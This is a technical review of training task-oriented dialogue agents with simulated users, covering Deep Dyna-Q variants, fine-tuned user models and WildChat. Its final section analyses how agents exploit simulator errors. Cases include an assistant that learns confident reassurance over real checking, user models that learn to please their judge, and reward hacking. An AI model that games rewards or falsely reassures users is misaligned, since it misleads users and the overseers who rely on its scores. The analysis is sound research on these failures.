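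| Version with the simulated customer | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imagined dialogues | 45% | 70% | 79% |
| $K=10$ | 57% | 55% | 48% |
| $K=10$, frozen world model | 35% | 24% | 0% |
| $K=10$, with a trained filter | 63% | 70% | 67% |
| $K=10$, with an untrained filter | 71% | 84% | 74% |

Training on imagined dialogues helped the agent for the first 100 epochs, but then made it much worse than training without them. When the user model was frozen, the agent ended up unable to book a ticket.

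The filter is a *discriminator*, a second network that estimates the probability $D(x)$ that a dialogue $x$ is real. Training raises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{imagined}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

which is high when the discriminator gives real dialogues probabilities near 1 and imagined ones probabilities near 0. The agent practises only on imagined dialogues that score between 0.45 and 0.55, where the discriminator can hardly tell the difference. The world model keeps producing dialogues until enough of them pass. Both networks continue to learn from real dialogues, so the standard should rise as the world model improves.

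The filter prevented the collapse, but it may not have worked for the intended reason, because the version that skipped the discriminator's training did at least as well as the full one. Each figure comes from only 150 test dialogues, so gaps of less than about ten points could be chance, but the table doesn't show that the learned judgment helped. By epoch 300, the agent without imagined dialogues was also ahead of the agent with the trained filter. The method's advantage was faster learning, and Su and colleagues chose epoch 100 for the first of their tests with people, in which their agent beat both the original Deep Dyna-Q and the agent without planning.

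In another experiment, the simulated customers began with simple requests, and the researchers added harder ones every 20 epochs. The filtered agent even outperformed one with five times as many real dialogues. This setting is closer to a deployed product, where users discover new things to ask for.

### Deciding when to ask a person

*Switch-based Active Deep Dyna-Q* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a network called the *switcher* to score how real each turn of a simulated dialogue looks. When a dialogue's average score falls below a threshold, the agent stops practising on simulated dialogues and returns to real users. The ratio of simulated to real experience can therefore change during training without anyone setting a schedule.

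They also changed what the agent practises. Deep Dyna-Q draws the imagined customer's goal at random, so an agent that books simple tickets perfectly continues to spend time on them. Wu and colleagues sorted goals into $k$ categories (128 in their experiment) and, before each imagined dialogue, drew a number for each category $i$:

$$p_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{k \ln(N) / n_i}$$

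Here $f_i$ is the agent's failure rate in the category, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and spread $\sigma_i$. The failure rate is based on $n_i$ test dialogues, and $N$ is the total number of test dialogues across all categories. The category with the highest number supplies the next goal. The agent therefore practises a category more if it often fails there, or if there have been too few tests to know how often it fails.

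With a fixed ratio of nine imagined dialogues to one real one, the agent's success rate fell from 68% at epoch 100 to 37% at epoch 300. The switching agent succeeded in 52% of dialogues at epoch 100, 85% at epoch 200 and 78% at epoch 300. The agent trained without imagined dialogues reached 67% at epoch 200 and 77% at epoch 300. As with the filter, the world model helped the agent reach a good success rate sooner but made little difference to its final one.

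Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Policy Learning for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, start from a fixed number of human interactions and ask where each should go. Their program first picks a goal by the same formula and lets the agent attempt it with the world model. The success rate in these attempts determines who takes part in the dialogue that the agent learns from:

| Success with the world model | Who takes part | Cost |
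|---|---|---|
| At least two thirds | The agent and the world model | 0 |
| Between one third and two thirds | The agent and a real user | 1 |
| At most one third | A real user, and a person in the agent's place | 2 |

A dialogue between two people requires the most human involvement, but it shows the agent a successful booking that it might take a long time to find by itself. With a budget of only 50 interactions, an agent that just imitated such dialogues did better than agents trained by reinforcement learning, with or without a world model, so imitation may be the better choice when very few sessions are available.

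In training with real people and a budget of 200 interactions, the budgeted agent reached 76% at epoch 200, compared with 67% for Deep Dyna-Q and 54% without planning. All three had used their full budgets by then, and a nine-point gain over Deep Dyna-Q from the same number of interactions is a good result. The gap was wider at epoch 100, at 75%, 42% and 30%, but that comparison favors the budgeted agent because its schedule allots most interactions early and declines steadily to almost none by the end. If training stopped at epoch 200, the last one reported, the budgeted agent would have used about 150 interactions by epoch 100, and the others about 100 each. In simulation, the choice of goals contributed more to the budgeted agent's gain than the schedule did.

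### Why the method does not transfer directly to language models

Q-learning has to find the action with the highest estimated value, which is the $\max$ in Sutton's rule. With a short list of dialogue acts, the network calculates a value for each act and picks the highest. A language model writing a 20-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{100}$ possible replies, too many to compare. *A Survey on Dialog Management* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early way round this, a network that scores candidate sentences by how well they fit the situation, but the candidates still have to be supplied.

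Returning to a fixed list of acts would not work well either. Dai and colleagues point out that the designers of a system that recommends electronics may not foresee a question about upgrading the operating system. When users ask it, a system without a suitable act can only give an irrelevant answer.

The short list of acts also helps the world model. A small network can learn something from 280 dialogues because it only has to predict which act comes next. A customer's actual words carry much more, including hesitation, misunderstanding and annoyance. Predicting them takes a language model with billions of parameters, which one new dialogue barely changes. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the agent in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. Reinforcement learning already needs many trial interactions, and using a language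 model adds the computation needed to generate every dialogue and update all those parameters.

Deep Dyna-Q also kept each real dialogue in memory and used it for many updates, because Q-learning can learn from experience that an older policy produced. GRPO and similar methods soon discard old conversations, so the agent learns less from each human session. The user model can keep learning from old sessions, as long as the assistant in them was reasonably like the current one.

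Language-model agents now train on hundreds of thousands of imagined dialogues with no real ones in between. Qian and colleagues' UserRL run, for example, had about 240,000 conversations, none of them with real people. If one in eleven had been real, as with $K=10$, the run would have needed about 22,000 human sessions, costing $55,000. A modern user model starts with far more knowledge of how people talk than Peng and colleagues' network had, so it can surely support a higher ratio of imagined to real dialogues, but the 2018 experiments began to go wrong at nine imagined dialogues per real one.

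### User models that change during training in 2025 and 2026

Dyna is still used where the environment is a program. The five game-playing agents in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) all follow its basic loop of collecting real experience, updating the world model, and training the policy on what the model generates. *Dyna-Think* (2025) applies the loop to language models. A single model collects rollouts in the real environment, learns to predict what its actions do there, and then learns to act better. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains web agents on both recorded expert sessions and rollouts in a learned model of websites, without visiting live sites during training.

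Most work with simulated users has instead kept the user fixed. Phan and colleagues froze their learned user model, yet agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when both were tested with nine other models playing the user. Freezing is therefore not always as harmful as it was for Deep Dyna-Q, perhaps because a language model trained on many human conversations has fewer gaps for an improving agent to encounter. But the nine test users were also models, so the comparison can't show whether people's responses would have changed as the agent improved. Pranav M R and colleagues trained entirely with prompted models as users and brought in 76 people only for the final test.

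*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to Deep Dyna-Q. A coding agent, Claude Code, reads the logs while another agent trains, looks for problems such as a simulated customer who reveals information too early, and changes the setup without stopping the run. Part of the simulated user consists of explicit rules that the coding agent can edit. Each time the system uses the simulated user, it applies these rules with probability $\epsilon$ and a language model otherwise. The coding agent can also adjust $\epsilon$, the language model's persona, the rewards and the training settings.

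On ColBench, a test in which agents must find out what a simulated user wants, a small agent's success rate rose from 20% with ordinary training to 60%. Much of this gain may not come from a better simulated user. Training with a user that was a fixed, equal mixture of rules and a language model gave 21%, about the same as with the language model alone, and Cai and colleagues do not separate the effect of later revisions to the user from that of new rewards and settings. The system also had up to five training runs to learn from its mistakes, and on ColBench it abandoned the first three.

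Unlike Deep Dyna-Q, Cai and colleagues' method corrects its simulated user without new human data. A coding agent edits the simulated user to try to improve training, whereas Peng and colleagues' world model changed when a person did something it had not predicted. Cai and colleagues warn that success in such benchmarks is not evidence that an agent will behave reliably with real users. An edit that makes the simulated customer more consistent may well help the agent learn while making the customer less like real callers.

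Nobody appears to have published the full loop for a language-model agent, in which new human sessions correct the user model between rounds of training. The loop would probably have to run in batches of hundreds or thousands of sessions, because updating a large model after each conversation would achieve little. It would also need a user model that can learn from what people write, whereas Deep Dyna-Q's network worked with a short list of acts.

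## Fine-tuning a language model on what real users wrote

A language model learns by predicting text, so it can learn to play a user directly from users' messages, without anyone first sorting them into dialogue acts. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built a well-known model of this kind, UserLM, in *Flipping the Dialogue*. Many later user models use the same training method with only one part changed.

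### Swapping the roles

An assistant normally learns from a conversation by predicting the assistant's replies. UserLM learns from the same conversation by predicting the user's messages. It also learns when the user stops, because a special marker after the assistant's last reply stands for the user leaving. A conversation with $K$ user messages therefore gives $K+1$ training examples. For a short exchange about a flight, they might be:

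| What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|
| A summary of the user's intent ("change a flight booking") | "can i move my fri flight to sat" |
| The summary, the first message and the assistant's refusal | "ok what if i cancel and rebook" |
| The summary and the whole conversation | The marker for leaving |

For one conversation, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{K+1} \log u_\phi(m_t \mid I, m_1, a_1, \ldots, m_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

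where $\phi$ stands for the user model's parameters, $I$ is the intent summary, $m_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply to it, and $m_{K+1}$ is the marker for leaving. If the model gave the user a 10% chance of leaving at the point where the user really left, that term is 2.3. At 50% it would be 0.7. The model reads the summary and the assistant's replies but does not learn to write them.

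GPT-4o read each finished conversation and summarized the user's intent. Naous and colleagues deliberately kept the summaries vague, because a model that gets every detail in advance just repeats the details. They still gave the model an intent because a developer couldn't assign it a task otherwise.

Naous and colleagues trained on about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat, after removing near-duplicates. These gave just over a million examples. They kept all of a user's conversations in the same split of the data, so no test user appeared in the training set. Training the eight-billion-parameter version took 227 hours on four processors. Starting from a base model, which has only learned to predict general text, worked better than starting from a model already trained as an assistant.

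### Whether better assistants make worse users

Naous and colleagues report that better assistants were worse at simulating users when prompted to do so. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. If the simulator answers, it has slipped back into the assistant's role. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o was also easier to distract from its original request.

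Llama models gave similar results on *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts real users' text, so lower is better. On WildChat, the eight-billion-parameter assistant had a perplexity of 21, and the one-billion-parameter assistant had 16.

The slogan overstates this evidence, which comes from two pairs of models released in 2024. In each pair, the larger model did better on three of the six behavioural measures. The larger Llama base model was also worse at predicting WildChat users than the smaller one (48 and 29). Neither base model had any assistant training, so that training can't fully explain the Llama result.

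Results from newer models suggest a more limited claim, that a stronger assistant may well understand better when a user would object but still write the objection like an assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma 3 models of three sizes to play users. The larger ones were better at complaining when real users had complained, but their writing was less like people's. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than all of them at both, though a Gemini model also did the judging.

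An assistant can score much lower when the simulated user is a model fine-tuned on what real users wrote. Naous, Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 coding and mathematics tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM revealed less of the necessary information and added its own demands far more often (44%, compared with 1%), such as requiring a function to be named "rabbit". Real users also add requirements, but nobody gave them the same tasks, so it is unclear which score is closer to what the assistant would get with real users. Invented demands would also be a problem for the booking assistant, because its reward depends on one correct final booking.

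### Rewarding replies that resemble the real one

Likelihood training teaches a model to predict the exact words a person wrote, although the same person might have expressed the same thing differently. Several groups therefore add a stage of reinforcement learning in which the *user model* writes its own reply and receives a reward for it. The obvious reward is the reply's similarity to the real one, as scored by another language model.

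That reward can fail badly. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found that the judge's scores rose throughout training while the model became much worse at predicting what people had really said. It had learned to please the judge. They got better results from a reward without a judge. The model first writes some private reasoning $z$ about what the person might say, and its reward is the average log-probability it then gives to each token of the real reply $m^*$:

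$$r(z) = \frac{1}{|m^*|} \log u_\phi(m^* \mid h, z)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far and $|m^*|$ is the reply's length in tokens. This average rose from −3.56 for the original model to −1.24, so the typical probability of a real token went from about 3% to 29%. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well or slightly worse.

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) kept the judge but had it score specific aspects of the user's state. A single similarity score doesn't show which parts of a reply are right. A reply that matches a real user's anger but takes the opposite side may score the same as one that takes the right side too cheerfully. HumanLM therefore trains the model to describe the user's state along six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style. For each training batch, the program picks one dimension, and the model writes several descriptions,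 such as "disagrees with the policy". The judge compares each description with what the real reply expressed and scores it from 0 to 1. The model also gets rewards for complete replies, which it writes after reasoning about the user's state.

HumanLM scored 16% higher than the best alternative at reproducing the main points of real replies, averaged over six collections of human writing. The gain was largest for book reviews (36%) and smallest for conversations with AI assistants (4%), the kind of writing that matters for training an agent. On those conversations, HumanLM scored 6.1 out of 100, a model trained on plain similarity scored 5.8, and UserLM scored 2.5. All three scores are low because it is very hard to guess what someone will type to a chatbot next. The comparison is also a little unfair to UserLM, which wasn't trained to reproduce main points.

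In a separate test, 111 people wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with responses from three models given a short profile of them. They judged HumanLM's response the most similar 41% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. This is a real but modest improvement, and the test covered comments on Reddit posts rather than turns in a conversation.

The same group first spent a month trying to avoid real data. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe training one model on 10,000 replies written by GPT-4o-mini and another on about 10,000 written by people, with the same algorithm and a similarity reward. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic replies but barely moved on the human ones. Qwen3-8B, a model from another company, could already predict GPT-4o-mini's replies easily, whereas people's replies were far more varied. Some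 mocked the original poster or analysed how Reddit works, which the synthetic replies almost never did.

Wu and Khatua do not report how the model trained on synthetic replies performed with real ones, so their experiment doesn't directly measure how much synthetic training hurts performance. It does show that a rising reward on synthetic users is poor evidence of progress.

### Rewarding replies that could pass for the user's

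Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, stopped asking for a match. In their method, Turing-RL, a judge sees a person's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one real and one from the model, in random order. It gives a score $s$ from 1 (surely the real one is human) to 7 (surely the model's is), and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

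A score of 4 means the judge can't tell the model from the real person. The reward stops rising at 5 because, in early experiments, the model learned to seem more human to the judge than the real person did.

Wang and colleagues asked 360 people recruited through Prolific to pick the real user's message from pairs of one real and one generated message. For conversations with assistants, they picked Turing-RL's message 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on similarity and 49% for one with only supervised fine-tuning. On Reddit comments, Turing-RL and the similarity model were both close to 50%. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so at 57% the model may still be exaggerating what people expect a user to sound like, even with the cap.

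Wang and colleagues also tried a slightly simplified version of Gandhi and colleagues' likelihood reward, which got lower scores from their judge than the other two. The two groups' results don't really contradict each other, because each group used a measure close to its own training goal, and Wang and colleagues did not include the likelihood version in their test with people.

Likelihood training helps a user model reproduce rare responses, which is an advantage for training agents that comparisons of single messages can fail to show. Suppose 19 of 20 customers accept an offer and one hangs up. Likelihood training has the lowest loss when the model gives hanging up a 5% chance. A judge that sees one message at a time may rate acceptance higher in every case because it is more typical, and a user model trained on those ratings could stop hanging up altogether. An agent trained with that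 user model would then get no practice with customers who hang up.

Turing-RL imitates particular people from their earlier messages, and some companies sell models of individuals too. Joon Sung Park co-founded one of them, Simile. His *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) built models of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The models predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. That result is impressive for surveys, but it doesn't show how well the models would simulate a person's turn-by-turn reactions to an agent that keeps misunderstanding them.

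### Learning what the user thought of the answer

Users often keep their opinion of an answer to themselves and simply rephrase the request. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained a user model to write down its opinion before each message. It produces a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instruction, whether the user will criticise or praise it, and a short summary of any feedback. If $z_t$ is this private evaluation and $h$ is the conversation up to the assistant's latest reply, the loss for one turn is

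$$-\log u_\phi(z_t \mid I, h) - \log u_\phi(m_t \mid I, h, z_t)$$

The first term trains the model to rate the answer, and the second trains it to write a message that fits the rating. When an agent trains with this user model, the rating can serve as the agent's reward, so no separate judge is needed.

WildChat's users gave no such ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred about 239,000 evaluations from the conversations, including the message the user sent next. It labelled 14% of the reactions as criticism, 1% as praise and the rest as neutral. The fine-tuned model therefore learned from Gemini's inferences about what users thought, which are least reliable for the many users who showed no opinion.

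A better check used 909 conversations in which the people themselves had rated the assistant. The trained models' ratings correlated at about 0.4 with people's ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. Making the trained model larger did not help. User models trained with the extra evaluations were slightly worse than those with ordinary fine-tuning at complaining when real users had complained.

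Naous, Boutilier and colleagues then trained a small assistant with several of these simulated users and measured how many requirements it met on a set of realistic requests.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 28.8% | 0 |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% | 2.10 |
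| Ordinary fine-tuning | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Trained with evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Trained with evaluations | Its own ratings | 41.4% | 2.45 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, and the choice of simulated user changed the result by less than two points. The reduction in computation is more impressive, at more than half, but it comes from removing the judge, which is also possible with a prompted user. Combining the roles of user and judge also means that an agent has only one model to fool. No real people tested these assistants. Suh and colleagues did test assistants with real people, and the one trained with a fine-tuned user did better than those trained with prompted users.

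Asking users what they were thinking would avoid much of the guesswork. Phan and colleagues used such accounts to train the user model in *MIMESIS*, taking them from ThoughtTrace, a 2026 dataset from other researchers. They first trained the model to predict users' next messages, as UserLM does. They then fine-tuned it on 2,155 ThoughtTrace conversations in which users had explained, turn by turn, why they wrote each message and how they understood the assistant's reply. A final stage of reinforcement learning covered 13 kinds of realistic behaviour. The self-reports are much scarcer than Gemini's labels, but they contain information that nobody could recover by reading the conversation later.

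### How small errors grow over a conversation

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a mathematical reason to make the user model accurate. Suppose that, at turn $i$, the simulated user's probabilities for the next message differ from a real user's by a total of $\delta_i$. If a conversation has $H$ turns and each can earn at most $R_{\max}$, then for any policy $\pi$ the average total rewards with real and simulated users satisfy

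$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H - i)\,\delta_i$$

An early error matters more because it affects every later turn. If the simulated user accepts a bad first edit when a real user would have asked for another, the rest of the conversation builds on that edit. With the same error $\delta$ at every turn, the limit is $15\,\delta R_{\max}$ for five turns and $55\,\delta R_{\max}$ for ten. The real difference may be far smaller than this worst case, but the increase explains why a user model that is adequate for short chats may not be for long ones.

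They propose fine-tuning the user model on human conversations and freezing it before the agent trains. In their experiments, however, Qwen3-235B played the user in the conversations used for fine-tuning. On a mathematics-tutoring task, the assistant's accuracy was 89.3% after training with a prompted user and 91.5% after training with the fine-tuned one, a difference within the variation between runs. The gain was clearer on document editing, where the score rose from 26.1 to 34.6. An assistant trained only on recorded conversations scored 33.8 on that task, so training with the prompted user was worse than training without a simulated user. These results show that a better simulated user helps, but because it was fine-tuned without human data, they can't show that the gain came from its being more like a person.

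### When a profile contains the old agent's mistakes

Developers want to choose which kind of user they simulate, so they often have a language model read each finished conversation and write a profile of the user. The user model then learns to write messages that fit the profile. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Controllable User Simulation* that this can turn a reaction to one agent into a fixed trait. A customer who got three useless answers may be labeled "easily frustrated". When a developer later uses that label to test a much better agent, the simulated customer still gets angry.

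In their simplest example, a shop can recommend one of two items. Customers buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations have the label "bought something". A new agent always recommends the first item, and real customers would buy it 80% of the time. But the simulator draws its labels from the old records, so half of its customers are set to buy and half are set not to, whatever the agent recommends. The new agent's measured success therefore stays at 50%. During training, such a user model would give the agent no reason to prefer the better item.

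Tennenholtz and colleagues found related distortions in practice. Real WildChat conversations in their data averaged 4.3 turns, while conversations with a user model trained on summaries of finished conversations averaged 7.4, apparently because the simulated user continued until everything in its summary had happened. They also collected conversations between people and shopping assistants with different styles, and tested user models on assistants not seen in training. With a very terse assistant, 12% of real users' messages were negative, compared with 27% of the standard user model's.

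They suggest three remedies. The profile can be limited to what was true before the conversation began, such as the user's goal or knowledge. The model can infer the user's mood at each turn from what has happened so far. Or it can be given a description of the agent, so that it learns how users react to each agent. Combining the last two reduced the share of negative messages to 12%, the same as for real users.

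The results on WildChat were more mixed. Working out the user's mood at each turn brought the average length down to 4.8 turns, but the simulated users refined an earlier request in only 30% of conversations, compared with 48% for real users. The developer also gives up some control. They can ask for an impatient customer but can't guarantee that the customer ends up angry, which should depend on the agent.

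UserLM's intent summaries come from finished conversations too. A vague summary such as "get help with an essay" probably does little harm, though it may include something the user thought of only because of the assistant's reply. Personality profiles are riskier. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, trained a simulated customer on 72,296 calls in which a Chinese company marketed financial products. Their profiles include traits such as agreeableness, which a model inferred from the finished call. A customer who was curt with a pushy caller could easily get a low score for agreeableness, and a simulated customer given that profile could then be curt with every agent.

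### Who is in WildChat

Several of these models were trained on WildChat, so its users strongly influence what simulated users are like. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, hosted a chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for people who build AI models, and logged conversations with anonymous users from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. They expect most users had some connection to the technology industry, and links on Reddit brought in others. About 22% of the addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. In a sample of opening messages in English, 62% asked for help with writing, often creative writing, and 7% were about code. At least one of two automatic filters flagged about 10% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

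The collection is also repetitive. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues started with 284,000 English conversations that had passed a toxicity filter, and fewer than half remained after they removed repeated prompt templates.

These people were talking to old assistants. Between April 2023 and May 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the replies in 76% of the conversations and early versions of GPT-4 produced them in the rest. The records contain many reactions to an assistant that forgets instructions or says it cannot open a link, but none to an agent that has just changed a file or cancelled a booking. A current agent will make different mistakes, and users now expect more of it.

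A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 but only partly solves this. *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a 2026 study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes of apparently non-conversational traffic in the later months, so it uses only data from before September 2024.

The main problem with using WildChat for long agent tasks is that its conversations are short. They average 2.5 user messages, and only 3.7% go beyond ten turns. About 59% have a single user message, so a user model can learn from them how to begin and when to leave, but not how to respond in between. Both teams led by Naous also limited each training example to 2,048 tokens, which is less than three average WildChat turns. That is too short for an hour with a coding agent, or for an exchange in which a user returns to find that the agent misunderstood the task 40 minutes earlier.

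Better records are starting to appear. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a 2026 collection of real sessions with coding agents, in which users corrected or interrupted the agent 44% of the time. That is about three times the share of critical reactions in their WildChat data, although the two studies counted differently. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead trained an eight-billion-parameter model on many kinds of human behaviour. Without further training, the model scored almost as well as real users for its reactions on τ-bench. But a company whose agent closes accounts or plans building work will probably find no public records of people using an agent for that, and will have to collect its own.

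## How training exploits errors in the user model, and how to limit it

Even a user model trained on excellent records gets some replies wrong, and those mistakes matter more in training than in testing. In a test against recorded conversations, each mistake counts only as often as its situation occurs in the records. But if a mistake lets bad behaviour score well, training an agent with the model reinforces that behaviour, and the mistake comes up more and more often. A user model that is accurate on average can therefore still train an agent to behave badly.

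### How small errors add up

Suppose the same booking assistant talks to a real customer and a simulated one, and the customers' replies can differ with probability 0.1 at each turn. The chance that the two conversations still match after ten turns could be as low as 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so up to 65% of conversations diverge. This upper limit is 41% after five turns and 88% after twenty. Many of these differences are harmless, since a customer who writes "yes please" and one who writes "ok" usually get the same booking. But if the only reward is 1 for a correct booking at the end, the assistant's success rate in ten-turn conversations could differ by as much as 65 percentage points between real customers and the simulator.

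A standard result called the *simulation lemma* limits how wrong a model's estimate of a policy can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original version, which in simpler notation is

$$|V^\pi - \hat{V}^\pi| \le h\,\epsilon_R + h(h-1)\,\delta$$

$V^\pi$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns with real users, and $\hat{V}^\pi$ is the average it earns with the user model. Each turn earns between 0 and 1 and counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma < 1$. The *effective horizon*, $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of turns that matter. $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward for any turn, and $\delta$ is the largest probability, in any situation, that a simulated reply differs from a real one. The second term grows with the square of the horizon, so in long conversations errors about what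 users do next matter more than errors about the reward.

Lobel and Parr show that this version is far too pessimistic, because it keeps adding new errors after the two conversations have already diverged completely. They track the overlap between the real and simulated conversations instead, as in the 0.9¹⁰ calculation, and get the smallest limit that is always true:

$$|V^\pi - \hat{V}^\pi| \le h\left(1 - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}\right)$$

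With no error in the reward and a 10% chance of a different reply at each turn, the two versions give:

| Effective horizon | Most a policy can earn | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 10 | 9 | 4.7 |
| 100 turns | 100 | 990 | 91 |

Even the better limit is weak for a policy trained in the user model. It applies to one policy at a time, but training compares many. The user model may overrate the policy that training chooses and underrate the one that would have been best with real people, so Lobel and Parr double the limit. At ten turns, the doubled limit is 9.5 out of a possible 10.

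The lemma also requires knowing the model's largest error in any situation, which nobody can measure for a user model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version, which uses the average error on the recorded data and adds a term for how far the new policy has moved from the one that produced the data. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a predictive model on one policy's experience and then continued to improve the policy. The model's error rose as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly when the model had been trained on more data.

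### When reassurance beats checking

Suppose the booking assistant earns a reward of 1 if the customer agrees at the end that the problem is solved. It can check carefully, by reading back the new flight and its cost and waiting for a yes. Or it can reassure the customer confidently that everything is taken care of, whatever the state of the booking. The success rates here are invented:

| What the assistant does | Success with real customers | Success in the simulator |
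|---|---|---|
| Careful checking | 70% | 90% |
| Confident reassurance | 30% | 95% |

Real customers ask which flight they are on and what it cost. The simulated customer usually says "great, thanks".

A simulator could realistically overrate careful checking by 20 points. Phan and colleagues report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real users and in 82.4–84.4% when leading language models played the user. Such an error does not harm training if it is the same for every policy. If the simulator also added 20 points to reassurance, reassurance would score 50% and training would favour checking. Training favours reassurance instead because the simulator adds 65 points to it and only 20 to checking.

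If the assistant reassures in a share $p$ of its conversations, its success rate is $0.90 + 0.05p$ in the simulator and $0.70 - 0.40p$ with real customers. Each increase in $p$ looks like a small improvement in the simulator. At $p = 0.5$, the simulated success rate has risen to 92.5% and the real one has fallen to 50%.

Reading the transcripts might not reveal the problem. Suppose each conversation has ten customer replies, and one undeserved "great, thanks" is enough to turn a failure into a success. The false successes then require only 20 wrong replies in 100 conversations when the assistant checks carefully, and 65 when it reassures the customer. Since 100 conversations contain 1,000 replies, 98% of the simulator's replies are right in the first case and 93.5% in the second. If the company's old assistant always checked carefully, a test on its records would give the 98% figure.

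*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) makes the same objection to judging any learned simulator by its average accuracy. A simulator that is 99% accurate can still fail at one crucial step, and a policy can learn to reach that step repeatedly.

Something like this may have happened in Wang and colleagues' document-editing experiment, described in the previous section. Training with a prompted user lowered the assistant's score from 32.2 before training to 26.1, and its conversations grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. Wang and colleagues blame the simulated user's agreeableness. It accepts flawed edits, so the assistant learns to be confidently wrong.

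That explanation doesn't quite fit their reward, which compared the final document with a reference text and ignored the user's approval. A leak seems to me a more likely explanation of the incentive than flattery, because the simulated user could see the reference text, and prompted users sometimes give such information away too early.

An assistant that learns to get the answer from the simulated user would do well in training but badly with a user who withholds it. Using a program to check the final booking would not prevent this either if the simulated customer reveals its $150 limit too easily.

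### Why some exploitable error almost always exists

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this kind of reversal into a definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ with real users and $J_{\hat{T}}(\pi)$ its average total reward with the user model. The user model is *exploitable* if there are two policies for which

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi)$$

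In the example, $\pi$ is careful checking and $\pi'$ is reassurance.

The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the set of available policies includes at least one policy along with all small variations of it. The two exceptions are when every policy scores the same under one of the transition functions, and when both functions rank all the policies identically.

The proof compares the direction of change that raises the real score fastest at each policy with the direction that raises the simulated score fastest. If they differ, some small change raises the simulated score and lowers the real one, so the policies before and after that change are an exploiting pair. If the directions are the same at every policy, both scores rank the policies identically. Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance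 of the best.

The theorem does not strictly cover language models, because a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible conversations and so can't produce every small variation of a policy. But the local argument needs only two directions that differ, and changes to a model's parameters can supply those too. More importantly, the theorem shows only that an exploiting pair exists. The difference in reward may be tiny, and training may never find the pair.

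*Reward hacking* involves the same kind of reversal with a different cause. The users behave as they really do, but the reward ranks policies wrongly, as when Composer learned to make invalid tool calls. In model exploitation, the reward is right but the user model predicts the consequences of the agent's actions wrongly. The paper shows that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, but the converse is not true. For example, if neither the reward nor the agent's choice of action depends on the state of the conversation, errors about users' replies cannot change any policy's score.

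Rewards and transition functions also differ when a developer has only a few candidate policies to choose from. For rewards, an imperfect substitute that never reverses the ranking of a finite set of policies nearly always exists. The paper finds no such guarantee for transition functions. Its counterexample is a task in which three policies keep the same ranking whatever the users do, so it doesn't show that comparing a few candidates in a simulator is usually unsafe.

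### How long a simulated conversation can safely be

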